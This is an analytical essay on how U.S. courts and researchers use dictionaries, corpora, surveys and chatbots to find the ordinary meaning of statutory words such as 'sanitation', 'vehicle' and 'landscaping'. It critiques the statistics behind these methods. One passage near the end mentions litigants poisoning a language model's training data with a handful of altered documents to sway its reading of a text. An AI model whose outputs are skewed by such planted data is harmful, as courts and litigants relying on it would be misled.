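*Wilson v. Safelite Group, Inc.* (2019) was a dispute over a company's plan for deferring executives' pay. If a federal pensions statute covered the plan, Dan Wilson could not sue under Ohio law. The statute covers a plan that "results in" employees putting off income for "periods extending to" the end of their employment or later. Wilson argued that "results in" meant "requires", and that his plan did not require employees to wait that long because they could take the money while still working there. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected his argument.

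Judge Amul Thapar agreed but wrote separately to recommend corpora. Because Congress passed the statute in 1974, he searched the Corpus of Historical American English for the 1960s and 1970s, and found no example in which "results in" could mean "requires". He argued that corpus evidence shows how the public used a phrase at the time, whereas dictionaries lag behind usage, and that it helps check judges' tendency to favour the definition they expected to find. He did not think judges should automatically adopt the most frequent use. He saw a corpus as one tool among several, likely to help most when dictionaries disagree.

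Judge Jane Stranch, who had written the court's main opinion, added a concurrence to answer him. She doubted that a *Sports Illustrated* article about cool spring weather in New York, or a book on managing farm animals, could reveal what Congress meant in a pensions law. A judge could leave out irrelevant sources, but she thought choosing which to leave out would be as subjective as picking helpful quotations from legislative history. Trained lexicographers already do this work. She did not want judges to become "armchair lexicographers", and she thought that encouraging litigants to try it would make things worse. If a case needed a corpus, she would leave the search to qualified experts.

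Stranch's objection to the farm book is weaker than it sounds. Wilson needed "results in" to have a sense that it may not have at all, and a book about livestock is reasonable evidence of whether that sense exists. Her own footnote gives 152 hits for the 1960s and 132 for the 1970s. If these were a random sample of usage, finding no examples in 284 lines would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the sense makes up no more than about one per cent of uses:

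1 − 0.05^(1/284) ≈ 0.01.

Her point about relevance is stronger for the other phrase Thapar searched, "extending to". He reported only one line that arguably supported Wilson, about a contract "extending to 1980". The statute refers to "periods extending to" an event, and the contract line is the only example he quotes that is about time. The others concern a park, a piece of decorative ironwork and a charity working in 42 countries. However, the contract line also fits the court's reading of "extending to" as "reaching".

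### "Sanitation"

Each of those decisions affected few people outside the courtroom, but *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Biden* (2022) ended the requirement to wear masks on American public transport. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had imposed the requirement in February 2021, citing a 1944 statute.

The first sentence of the relevant provision lets officials make regulations they judge necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The second says that, to carry out "such regulations", they may provide for "inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination", the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures". Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, of the federal trial court in Tampa, held that the second sentence limits the first, so the mask order had to fall under something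 on the list. The government argued that the order was "sanitation" or something similar.

Mizelle took two senses of "sanitation" from dictionaries of the period. In the first, it means cleaning something or removing filth, and her examples included rubbish collection, washing with soap and plumbing. In the second, it means keeping something clean, as air filters, gowns and masks do. Of the two, only the second would make the mask order lawful. In a footnote, she rejected a third and broader sense, anything to do with public health, because it would make "fumigation" and "disinfection" redundant.

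She then searched the Corpus of Historical American English for "sanitation" and variants such as "sanitary" and "sanitize" in texts from 1930 to 1944, which produced 507 lines. She reported that cleaning was the most frequent sense, and that uses about keeping something clean were "by far the least common", at around 5 per cent, which would be about 25 lines. She did not report how many lines fitted the cleaning sense or how many were unclear. Anyone can repeat the search, but the opinion doesn't show how she classified the results.

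The count was one of four reasons she gave for choosing the cleaning sense. She had already argued that the neighbouring words describe acts that change something's condition, as fumigating a room does. She also argued that the government's reading would make those words redundant, and that officials had historically used the power against particular sources of disease. She concluded that a mask was not sanitation because it "cleans nothing".

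She also gave reasons that didn't depend on the word's meaning. She reasoned that the provision concerned property, not people, and that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had wanted to grant such a large power. She faulted the CDC for skipping the usual public comment period and for not explaining its decision adequately. She would very probably have struck down the order without the corpus. The search appeared to give independent support to her reading of the context.

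Gries and colleagues (2022) reexamined the same evidence in *Unmasking Textualism* and reached the opposite conclusion about the statute. They first disagree with Mizelle about the two senses of "sanitation". She relied heavily on the Funk & Wagnalls *New Standard Dictionary*, whose editors number the separate senses of a word but gave "sanitation" a single unnumbered definition. Its three clauses covered measures for preserving public health, the "removal or neutralization" of things that injure health, and the practical use of sanitary science. Mizelle used the first clause for keeping things clean, the second for cleaning, and the third for the sense she rejected in the footnote. If the editors meant all three as a single sense, she did not need to choose between them. She also replaced "health" with "cleanliness", which matters because a passenger's mask does little to keep a bus clean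 but may well preserve public health.

The definitions affect the count because a coder has to define the categories before sorting anything into them. Mizelle lists rubbish collection as a way of cleaning, while Gries and colleagues list it as a way of maintaining cleanliness. Both descriptions are sensible, since taking the rubbish away cleans the street and also stops it from getting dirty. But the same line about a rubbish truck would count against the mask order under her scheme and for it under theirs. Sewers and plumbing, which she found often and treated as cleaning, raise the same difficulty.

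Mizelle also chose which words to include. When the team searched for "sanitation" alone, from 1930 to 1945, it found 253 lines, so about half of Mizelle's 507 were uses of related words. Related words can develop different meanings, and *Black's Law Dictionary* defined "sanitary" as pertaining to health, which fits the government's reading better than hers. Without her coding, nobody can tell whether the extra lines favored her reading or the government's.

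Proper names are a further problem. Of the 253 lines, 86 referred to sanitation departments and another 32 to sanitation boards, commissions and similar bodies, for a total of 118, or 47 per cent. A report that the Department of Sanitation has a new commissioner is almost no evidence of what the word covers. If a coder counts every such name as cleaning because these departments collect rubbish, that sense gets nearly half the lines from names alone. The team also makes another careless error. After removing the names, it discusses "the remaining 118 uses", but 118 is the number of names removed, and 135 uses remain.

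Many of those other lines don't fit clearly into either category. One writer of the period thought that "more sanitation, medicine, education" might reconcile East African villagers to colonial rule. Another described captives packed on ships "without proper sanitation". In both lines, "sanitation" could mean cleaning, keeping things clean or public health in general. A coder given only two senses has to guess, and may well pick the one that already seems right.

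The team did not recode all the lines, so the re-analysis doesn't supply a better percentage. It gives good reasons to distrust the 5 per cent figure but doesn't show that the preventive sense was common. A careful recount might still find that most lines were about rubbish and sewage. As in the glove compartment example, that wouldn't settle the case either, because city newspapers of the 1930s had plenty to report about rubbish, whether or not their readers would have called a mask a sanitation measure.

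The team's conclusion that the order was lawful depends more on grammar. "Such regulations", in the second sentence, refers to the regulations authorised in the first. Gries and colleagues therefore read the second sentence as adding powers to enforce those regulations, not as limiting what they can require. They also argue that filtering the air belongs with fumigation and disinfection under "other measures". The Supreme Court had briefly considered the same provision in 2021, when it blocked a ban on evictions, and thought that the second sentence illustrated the kinds of measures the first allowed. Justice Breyer dissented, taking much the same view that the team later defended. The argument from "such regulations" seems to me stronger than anything either side drew from the corpus, and it can't be refuted by counting uses of "sanitation".

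Eleven days after Mizelle's ruling, another judge in the same district upheld the CDC's mandates in a separate case, *Wall v. CDC* (Mondor, 2023). The government appealed Mizelle's decision. In 2023 the appeals court found the case moot because the mask order had ended, and vacated her ruling without deciding what "sanitation" meant.

### How common the practice is, and whether experts would help

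*A Practical Primer on Law and Corpus Linguistics*, an early survey in the Utah Bar Journal, found eleven judicial opinions that mentioned corpus linguistics but briefs applying it in only eight cases. Judges often took up the method before lawyers did. The primer describes a 2018 decision in which a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ran its own search for "rural district". That decision predates Thapar's *Safelite* opinion, which Lutz and Beaton, writing on a blog about the Sixth Circuit, thought was the first federal opinion to rely on a corpus.

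The practice then spread within Thapar's court. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The Corpus Linguistics Bug* names five of the court's judges who had written or joined opinions using corpus evidence by the time of a later case, *Fulkerson*. These figures are several years old and do not show how many courts used or refused corpus evidence in 2025 and 2026. But judges still rely mostly on dictionaries and intuition. Even if the number of opinions had grown a hundredfold from the primer's eleven, it would be about half a per cent of the 223,000 cases that Mouritsen found using the phrase "ordinary meaning".

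Briefing by both sides would probably have caught the worst mistakes. A government lawyer with Mizelle's spreadsheet could have found the department names and the "sanitary" lines in an afternoon, before the ruling took effect. Rasabout's lawyer could have pointed out that accidental single shots have little bearing on a man who fires twelve times. A court that wants to run its own search could send the coded lines to both sides and invite a response, which would cost far less than hiring experts. Durrant thought lawyers could often do the analysis themselves, and Thapar also wanted the parties to brief it.

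Experts could help with problems that lawyers are likely to miss. A linguist would have asked whether "sanitation" had two senses before counting them. Two coders who did not know which reading helped which side could sort the same lines separately and report how often they agreed. But the majority in *Rasabout* was right to worry about cost, because a corpus study that only one side can pay for might be worse than none. This concern is especially strong in criminal cases, where the prosecution can often afford an expert more easily than the defendant can.

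Neither remedy would have settled *Harris*. Both sides could search the same corpus, and they did not dispute which words appeared next to "information". An expert could have explained that some adjectives negate the noun they modify, but the judges would still have had to decide whether "false" negates "information". In *Health Freedom*, too, a perfect count would have left open whether a 1944 statute covers only what people usually called sanitation at the time.

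## Dictionaries, corpora, surveys and GPT on "vehicle"

A famous example in legal theory is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented it in 1958 to show that a general word has a clear core and a doubtful edge. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Lon Fuller, his American opponent, replied that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose, and asked whether this one would stop a town from mounting a Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. Courts have had to decide similar questions. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1931 that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law on stolen motor vehicles, while an Iowa court held in 1973 that an aircraft was one.

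Researchers have since tried dictionaries, corpora, surveys and language models on the word "vehicle", often with the same list of objects, so the tools can be compared directly.

### What Lee and Mouritsen found

*Webster's Third* defines a vehicle as a "means of carrying or transporting something". Bicycles and aeroplanes fit that definition, but so do many things that nobody would keep out of a park. Lee and Mouritsen therefore looked at usage, using collocate lists and concordance lines as they had for "carry".

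In the NOW Corpus, the words that appeared most often near "vehicle" included "electric", "motor", "driver" and "fuel". Neither "airplane" nor "bicycle" was among the top fifty collocates. Lee and Mouritsen concluded that "vehicle" is probably used most often for cars. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, they added that other corpus data contained a few examples of bicycles being called vehicles, but none of airplanes. They left open whether a possible use of a word can be ordinary if it does not appear in the data.

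### Tobia's experiments

Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, checked these tools against the judgments of living people, since nobody can survey the readers of 1787. If a modern dictionary does badly on this test, Tobia argues, there is little reason to expect an older and smaller dictionary to do better for its own time.

For the first experiment, Tobia recruited 206 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them at random into three groups. One group said whether each of ten objects was a vehicle. The second group saw the *Webster's Third* definition of "vehicle", presented as the definition of "ailac", a word he had made up. The third group saw the top collocates and nine concordance lines for "vehicle" from the NOW Corpus, again with "ailac" in its place. Both of these groups then said which objects were ailacs. The invented word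 kept them from relying on what they already knew about vehicles.

The dictionary group gave roughly the same answers as the people who relied on their own sense of the word. The corpus group was much stricter. Only about half of its members counted a bus as a vehicle, and the group's answers were too narrow for five of the ten objects.

Tobia then repeated the experiment with 25 objects and 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public. He added crutches, a zip line and a shoulder carrier for babies to test whether a dictionary definition would lead people to count too many things as vehicles, and it did. Among the judges who had only the definition, 32 per cent accepted crutches as a vehicle, compared with 8 per cent of those who used their own judgment. Most of the judges who had only the definition also accepted the baby carrier.

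The judges who used a corpus erred in the other direction. Only 68 per cent of them counted a bus as a vehicle, compared with every judge in the own-judgment group. For a horse-drawn carriage, the figures were 25 and 83 per cent. About four in five corpus judges rejected the aeroplane, which most of the other judges accepted. Each group had only about 32 judges, so the individual percentages are rough. But the students and the public showed much the same pattern, and legal training made little difference to how people used any of the tools.

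The last and largest experiment had 2,835 participants. Tobia used ten words, including "carry", "interpreter", "weapon" and "furniture", and drew on a different corpus and dictionary. The answers again diverged, so the problem isn't limited to "vehicle".

### How many people answered

Tobia shared data with Engel and McAdams, whose *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024) gives the exact figures for the members of the public who used their own judgment.

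| Object | Called it a vehicle (%) |
|---|---|
| Truck | 97 |
| Ambulance | 93 |
| Golf cart | 88 |
| Moped | 82 |
| Helicopter | 78 |
| Horse-drawn carriage | 75 |
| Aeroplane | 74 |
| Bicycle | 67 |
| Truck used as a war memorial | 66 |
| Electric wheelchair | 51 |
| Canoe | 45 |
| Skateboard | 32 |
| Toy car | 30 |
| Drone | 19 |
| Roller skates | 15 |
| Crutches | 5 |

Engel and McAdams describe these as the answers of 2,835 people, and later work repeats the number, but it can't be right. Tobia's last experiment had 2,835 participants in total, spread over ten words and four conditions, or about 70 for each combination. The unrounded percentages are also all whole multiples of 1/73 (the bicycle's 67.12 per cent is 49/73), so it seems that 73 people judged these objects.

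With 73 people, the margin of error near the middle of the scale is about 11 percentage points either way. The true figure could be from 56 to 78 per cent for bicycles and from 34 to 57 per cent for canoes, so the survey does not establish whether most people think a canoe is a vehicle. The list of objects also included "vehicle" itself, and five of the 73 said it was not a vehicle, so a few points at either end of the scale are probably careless answers.

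### Which tool widens the category and which narrows it

Another of Tobia's experiments suggests why the tools disagree. He asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each of the original ten objects was "a prototypical vehicle" and whether it was "technically a vehicle". He then took the ratings from the 82 people who passed a comprehension check and compared them with the answers from his first experiment.

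| Answers from the first experiment | Correlation with "prototypical" | Correlation with "technically" |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus group | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary group | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Own judgment | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Ten objects is a small sample for a correlation, but the pattern fits the rest of his results. A corpus search mostly finds prototypical examples, because writers mention those most often. A dictionary definition has to cover every member of the category, so it is short and general, and it also covers some things that aren't members. The two sources also differed in *Muscarello*, where the dictionaries Breyer cited supported the broad reading and the later corpus count supported the narrow one.

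Tobia thinks both criteria have a place in law. A ban on "any and all vehicles" suggests the broad reading, and a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" suggests the narrow one. If he is right, a judge has to work out which criterion the rule requires before choosing a tool, and can't use either tool to do so.

He also calculated how often someone who relied on one tool alone would get the wrong answer. This depends on how many people must accept an object before it falls within the ordinary meaning, so Tobia tried cut-offs of 50, 75 and 90 per cent. The average error was 30, 43 and 51 per cent for judges with the dictionary, and 30, 23 and 21 per cent for judges with the corpus. The two tools do equally well if a bare majority is enough, but the corpus looks much better if near-unanimity is required. His summary figure, an error in every three to five cases, therefore depends on the same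 unsettled question as the village hall's drinks bill. It also probably understates the corpus's error rate, which averaged about 40 per cent across all ten words at every cut-off.

Lee and Mouritsen replied that Tobia's corpus condition did not test their method fairly. The invented word does seem to be a problem. Someone who reads nine lines about drivers, wet roads and hybrid engines could sensibly conclude that an "ailac" is a motor vehicle, and would then be right to reject a bicycle. Tobia answers that over 70 per cent of participants accepted several objects, so they can't have thought that only one was correct. But they could still have taken "ailac" to mean a motor vehicle, since cars and trucks are both motor vehicles. Unlike the participants, a judge who opens a corpus already knows the word "vehicle" and has read the statute. As Tobia acknowledges, his error rates apply to someone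 who relies on the definition or the corpus data alone, and they do not estimate how often real judges go wrong.

### Inferring from absence

Lee and Mouritsen found no corpus example of an aeroplane being called a vehicle, but 74 per cent of Tobia's participants said that an aeroplane is one. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a word excludes something because the word is never used for it in a corpus, even a very large one.

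The fallacy overlooks how writers choose words. Someone writing about an aeroplane nearly always has a reason to call it an aeroplane, since "vehicle" is less specific. Writers choose the general word when they don't know the type or don't care about it, as in a police report about a car that nobody identified. The absence of aeroplanes from examples of "vehicle" therefore shows little more than that English has a better word for them.

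The absence of a use from a corpus can still be good evidence when the question is whether a word has a certain sense at all, as it was in Judge Thapar's search for "results in". Nobody doubts that "vehicle" has a sense broad enough to include aeroplanes. The dispute is about whether its ordinary sense includes them, and a count of examples is much weaker evidence for that.

Appearing in a corpus does not guarantee that something is a vehicle in the ordinary sense either, because a set phrase can contain a word that few people would choose on their own. The collocates Tobia showed his participants included "unmanned" and "aerial", presumably from "unmanned aerial vehicle", a technical name for a drone. Only 19 per cent of people in the survey called a drone a vehicle.

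Corpora and surveys need not conflict as sharply as they do here. Engel and McAdams cite later corpus work in which the attested uses of "vehicle" closely matched the majority's judgments in Tobia's survey. This supports the use of corpora, but it also means that Lee and Mouritsen's search missed uses that a different search could find. Anyone who relies on a use's absence from the results should first show that the search would have found it if it were in the corpus.

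### Four ways to ask GPT

A good survey takes time and money, so Engel and McAdams tried to get the same answers from a language model. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, each question 100 times with its randomness switched on, hoping that its answers would vary roughly as those of 100 people do. They chose it over the more accurate GPT-4 because they wanted to see minority answers and feared that GPT-4 would suppress them.

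They tried four prompts on the 25 objects and compared each set of results with the survey. A difference conventionally counts as significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| What they asked | What GPT did | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a vehicle? | Gave the same answer all 100 times for 14 objects | 0.0054 |
| Define "vehicle", then classify the object | Became more certain still | 0.0018 |
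| What percentage of survey participants said yes? | Gave averages close to the middle for almost everything | 0.0019 |
| How many said yes, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all"? | Came fairly close, but was too generous to toy cars, drones and roller skates | 0.2798 |

The first prompt is closest to what a judge would type. At least 85 per cent of GPT's answers to it were "yes" for wheelchairs, toy cars and drones, which 51, 30 and 19 per cent of people, respectively, had accepted as vehicles. Asking the model to define the word first, a technique that often improves reasoning, made its answers match people's slightly less well.

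Engel and McAdams regard the fourth prompt as a success and a first proof of concept. They add that failing to find a difference does not prove that the two sets of answers are the same, and they advise sceptical users to check the results with other methods. However, they picked this prompt after three others had failed, and judged it on the same 25 objects they had used to test those three. Someone who keeps trying prompts will eventually find one that fits. A better test would have been to keep the fourth prompt unchanged and try it on "weapon" or "furniture", for which Tobia also had survey answers.

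The fourth prompt also changed GPT's task from deciding what a vehicle is to predicting what people said in a survey. That may well be the more useful task, since Engel and McAdams were trying to reproduce the survey. But a lawyer with a new word and no survey cannot tell whether the prompt still works. Three of the four approaches were sensible but gave bad answers, and the survey was needed to identify which ones.

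### Gries's vehicle scores

Gries distrusts chatbots as tools for finding ordinary meaning, partly because their answers vary and partly because he expects their reliability to fall quickly for the language of earlier periods. But he finds them useful for suggesting features that make something a vehicle, such as carrying people or having a motor. His 2026 article uses features like these in a simpler model whose results anyone can reproduce. The model is a streamlined version of the approach in *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning* (Gries, Slocum and Tobia, 2024).

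The method uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers that software calculates from the words around it. Words that people use in similar surroundings get similar numbers. Gries took a ready-made set that covers 840 billion words of web text. He measured how similar each feature is to "vehicle", which gives the feature's weight w, and how similar each candidate object is to each feature, which gives s. The object's score is the weighted average:

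score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Cars scored 0.51 and trucks 0.50, followed by boats and planes at 0.44, buses at 0.41 and bikes at 0.38. Pants scored 0.15 and a roach 0.06. As a check, he included "courage" as a feature, and it received almost no weight.

The ranking is sensible at both ends, but a court needs to know which things count as vehicles, and the scores don't set a cutoff. A rocket scored 0.29 and a table 0.26. The ranking also oddly put buses below boats and planes, although 95 per cent of Tobia's participants accepted a bus as a vehicle and only 74 per cent an aeroplane. This is probably because embeddings measure whether words occur in similar surroundings, not whether one thing is a kind of another, so a garage might well score higher than a pair of roller skates.

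Features have the advantage that they can be applied to things that did not exist when a law was passed. Gries asked whether a Segway, the two-wheeled electric scooter, would have been a vehicle in 1950s American English. He weighted the features with a corpus from that decade and gave the Segway a score of 0.92, against 0.995 for a car. But he entered the Segway's features by hand, including the maximum value for having a motor, so the high score mostly reflects his own entries. He presents the analysis as a proof of concept and suggests that surveys or legal definitions could supply the numbers instead.

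### Kruse's simulated participants

In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, a comment on Gries's article in the same journal, Kruse (2026) objects that courts would need experts to run such a method, and that judges could not easily choose between opposing experts. He prefers to improve on Engel and McAdams by simulating the people whom the percentages represent.

Kruse listed ten characteristics that might affect how someone understands "vehicle", such as age, education and whether they own one. He generated 2,835 imaginary participants with a realistic mix of these characteristics and sorted them into groups of 25 similar people. He gave GPT-4o a profile of each group's most common traits and asked it to predict, on the same seven-step scale, how many members would call each object a vehicle. He also told the model that people in online surveys don't always pay attention. He repeated every prediction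 50 times and averaged the results.

GPT-4o therefore answered for about 113 typical profiles rather than 2,835 separate individuals. The 2,835 imaginary people stand in for a survey group that probably had 73 members.

Kruse compared his averages with the survey using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as Engel and McAdams had done, and obtained a p-value of 0.915. The test takes each set of 25 percentages and asks, for every possible threshold x, what share of the objects fall at or below it. In the survey, 11 of the 25 objects were at or below 50 per cent, so the share at that threshold is 0.44. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares at any threshold:

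D = max | F(x) for the survey − F(x) for GPT |.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of numbers came from the same distribution, not the probability that the simulation is right, so it does not mean a 91.5 per cent chance of that. It also does not show that the simulation and the survey are equivalent, because a test with only 25 objects on each side misses large differences. The p-value implies that Kruse's largest gap was 4 objects out of 25, and the gap would have had to reach 10 to be statistically significant. A simulation could therefore put nine more objects than the survey did on one side of some threshold and still pass.

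The test also compares the two lists of percentages without matching them by object. Suppose a model swapped the survey's figures for trucks and crutches, predicting that 97 per cent of people call crutches a vehicle and 5 per cent call a truck one, and matched the survey exactly on everything else. The two lists would contain the same 25 numbers, so the test would give a perfect result, with a D of 0 and a p-value of 1, despite the two large errors.

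Kruse's model did not do this. He also plotted its predictions for each object, and nearly all of them are close to the survey results. That is much better evidence than the p-value. To show equivalence, he could have set a tolerable error in advance, perhaps ten points per object, and then tested whether the data ruled out anything larger.

The survey results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, since Tobia's article had been public for years and many others discuss it. Kruse accepts that he can't rule this out but argues that it doesn't explain his result. If the model were reproducing the published averages, he would expect Engel and McAdams to have got the closer match, because they asked for the averages directly. This argument would be persuasive if both studies had used the same model, but Engel and McAdams used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Kruse used GPT-4o, a later model that may have memorized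 more. Researchers could settle the question by choosing a word that no survey has covered and recording the model's predictions before asking people.

Both models are old as of late 2026, and a current one might do better or worse with the same prompts. Kruse has turned his procedure into a website with fixed prompts and settings, so litigants can't keep rewording the question until they get the answer they want. This is an improvement on a chatbot if the fixed prompt works for words other than "vehicle".

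### Whether the survey is the right benchmark

Engel and McAdams call the survey their "ground truth", and Kruse calls it the gold standard. Lee and Mouritsen had already objected that a survey gives no privileged access to what speakers know about their language, because it records how people perform on one task and their answers depend on the task. If the survey doesn't establish what a word means, a model that reproduces its results perfectly has learned only to predict survey answers. Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert have since argued, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, that corpora remain better evidence than chatbots.

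Tobia's own data give this objection some support. People's yes-or-no answers correlated at 0.99 with their ratings of what is "technically" a vehicle, but at only 0.72 with their ratings of what is prototypical. People seem to give the technical answer when asked simply whether something is a vehicle, so that question may favour the broad criterion and make a corpus look worse than a different question would.

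But ordinary meaning is supposed to be what ordinary people understand, so what they say about a word must be some evidence of its meaning. Judges, students and the public also gave very similar answers, which would be surprising if the survey measured only noise. Engel and McAdams accept that surveys are imperfect and treat them as one source to combine with others. That seems right, and it would be odd to reject surveys for being indirect while relying on newspaper articles that weren't written to define anything.

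The more serious problem is that Tobia's participants never saw the rule "no vehicles in the park". They said whether each object was a vehicle, and 93 per cent said an ambulance was. Few of them would have said that the rule keeps out an ambulance on its way to someone having a heart attack. Engel and McAdams later told GPT about the park ban, along with other rules and several possible purposes, but they had no survey answers to compare with GPT's.

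## Asking chatbots what "landscaping" means

Judge Kevin Newsom asked two chatbots about "landscaping", but he had no survey to check their answers against, as Engel and McAdams did for GPT's answers about "vehicle". Waldon and colleagues note that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan had already used chatbots to interpret the law. But in his 2024 opinion, Newsom explains his reasoning at length and reprints his questions about the word and the chatbots' answers, so anyone can check how much he learned from them.

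### A trampoline in Alabama

James Snell ran a landscaping company in Fairhope, Alabama. The Westons hired him for a backyard project that included planting trees and shrubs, laying sod, installing sprinklers and sinking a trampoline to ground level. For the trampoline, he dug a pit, put in a drain and a pump, built concrete-block retaining walls and added a wooden cap to make them look better. Then he unboxed the trampoline, assembled it and lowered it into the pit. A few years later, a girl fell off it and, according to her father's lawsuit, hit her face on the board around the edge. Her father sued the Westons and later Snell.

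Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His liability policy covered an injury only if it arose from a listed operation, and the only one listed was "Insured performs landscaping". The policy did not define "landscaping". The trial judge looked at the dictionary definitions the parties supplied and ruled that installing a trampoline was not landscaping in the common, everyday sense.

The federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld that result in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), but Judge Branch's opinion for the court did not decide what "landscaping" means. On his insurance application, Snell had ticked "No" beside a question about "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Alabama law makes the application part of the policy, so Snell would have lost even if the court had read "landscaping" in his favour. Newsom joined this opinion in full. His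 concurrence addresses a question the court did not need to answer, so the chatbots' answers did not affect the outcome.

### Newsom's two questions

Newsom had spent hours on the word before it became clear that the case could be decided on the application instead. He started with dictionaries. *Webster's* connected landscaping with altering the plant cover, and *Oxford* included changing the contours of the ground and adding ornamental features. Snell's brief also quoted Wikipedia's much broader definition, which covered any activity that modifies the visible features of land.

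Newsom wanted a single criterion and couldn't find one that worked. If landscaping had to be natural, it would exclude walkways and outdoor lights. If its purpose had to be aesthetic, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. He had once regraded his own yard and thought of that as landscaping. The photographs of Snell's pit didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why, and he didn't want to decide a case on a gut reaction. He wondered aloud what answer ChatGPT would give, and one of his clerks typed in a question.

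Asked "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?", ChatGPT described it as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples ranging from planting trees to installing paths, fences and water features. Newsom found this more sensible than he had expected, and it matched his impression that the word isn't limited to plants or to decoration. He worried about accepting the definition just because he agreed with it, so he asked a more specific question: "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping".

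Google's Bard gave a similar definition but a different answer about the trampoline. It said that installing the trampoline counts as landscaping if the word means any change to the visible features of land, but not if it means planting and maintaining vegetation, and that neither view is right or wrong. Newsom called this "more equivocal" in a footnote and concluded from both chatbots' answers that Snell's work "just might be landscaping".

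Bard's answer was arguably better because it identified the two senses the parties disputed. On Lee and Mouritsen's scale, ChatGPT's "can be considered" shows at most that the broad use is possible or acceptable, which was already clear without a chatbot.

The trampoline question also left out the retaining walls and the board on top of them, which the girl had allegedly hit. These facts mattered under the policy because Snell argued that his site work was landscaping and that the injury arose from it. Bard's first answer had listed building a retaining wall as an example of landscaping. Even a reliable answer about installing a trampoline would not have settled Snell's argument.

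### The case for chatbots and the risks

Newsom asks judges only to consider whether chatbots might provide some evidence alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation. He rejects asking a chatbot about a word and then mechanically applying the answer. He initially thought consulting chatbots was ludicrous, but ended up at "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

Newsom's main reason is the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 400 to 500 billion words, and as he understands it, such data range from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. Many people must have used "landscaping" in that text, on company websites, in advertisements and in blog posts about their own gardens. He infers that a model can make useful predictions about how ordinary people use the word.

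He also thinks that models handle context well, since they easily distinguish a bat in an attic from a bat in a baseball player's hands. They are cheap and easy to use for both judges and the public. His own queries were free, while the online *Oxford English Dictionary* requires a subscription.

Newsom admits that he doesn't know exactly what the models were trained on, but he points out that most people don't know how editors put dictionaries together either. Judges rarely explain why they picked one definition over another, whereas he disclosed his prompts and the answers. He also prefers chatbots to surveys, because courts don't have the time or money to run them, and to corpora, because critics say their compilers have too much discretion over what to include.

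That last complaint also applies to chatbots, because somebody still chooses the texts. Newsom himself notes that AI companies sample the web and refine the samples before training. A judge can find out much more about the choices behind a public corpus than about those behind ChatGPT.

He considers hallucination, a model's production of false statements, one of the most serious objections. He expects it to become rarer, and he thinks it matters less for a general question about meaning than for a question with one specific answer. He adds that lawyers get things wrong too, sometimes on purpose. But while anyone can look up an invented court case and find that it does not exist, a false statement about how people use "landscaping" is much harder to catch, especially when the judge already believed it.

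Another risk is that the training data leave out people who write little online, who may be disproportionately poor or rural. Newsom thinks this is serious but not fatal, since dictionaries also depend on written sources. He gives an example of a related problem with regional words. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described only the sled. *Merriam-Webster* also lists a stocking cap, a sense it labels chiefly Southern and Midland. Newsom's court hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so the cap may well be the ordinary meaning for some of the people whose cases it decides.

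Lawyers and judges might also shop around for a model or a wording that gives the answer they want. Newsom replies that they can already do this with dictionaries, and that disclosure helps. He also considers whether a litigant could plant text in the training data, or an AI company that is itself a litigant could tamper with its own model. He finds it almost inconceivable that an outsider could secretly add enough text to make a difference. However, Waldon and colleagues cite research suggesting that a handful of altered documents can change how a model interprets a text, so the size of the training data may offer less protection than he assumed.

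His last worry is a slide towards robot judges, which he doesn't expect because he thinks the law will always need human judgment in grey areas.

Newsom thinks his general question was better than the one about the trampoline, because a chatbot, like a dictionary, should help explain what a word means, and the judge should apply it. He recommends that future users try several prompts and models and report the whole range of answers. They might also repeat a question and count the results, or ask the model how confident it is. For older laws, he would like developers to let users limit a query to a particular period. Newsom followed some of this advice later in 2024, in a case about the phrase "physically restrained". Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, expects the practice to spread but thinks practical problems make widespread adoption undesirable for now.

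### Using a word and judging it

Newsom's main argument is that a model trained on so much ordinary usage should be able to report what words ordinarily mean. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a paper on how researchers study language about language, describes the same rationale, under which a model's conclusions about meaning should be accurate, perhaps even superhuman.

A very large collection of text isn't necessarily representative. Lee and Egbert point out in The Volokh Conspiracy that OpenAI says only that it uses public web pages, licensed material and text from users and trainers, which doesn't identify whose language it meant to represent. Even if the training data represented ordinary American English perfectly, the model would still have to be able to report the patterns in it, and Waldon and colleagues argue most effectively against the assumption that it can.

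Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means calls for a metalinguistic judgment, which is a claim about a word. "Landscaping means improving the look of a yard" is such a claim, whereas "we paid a firm to do the landscaping" only uses the word. Training data contain claims as well as uses, because the web is full of dictionary entries, textbooks and forums for people learning English. These claims are the obvious model for a chatbot's answer, since people usually answer questions about meaning that way. The chatbot may therefore repeat what people say about a word without summarising how they use it.

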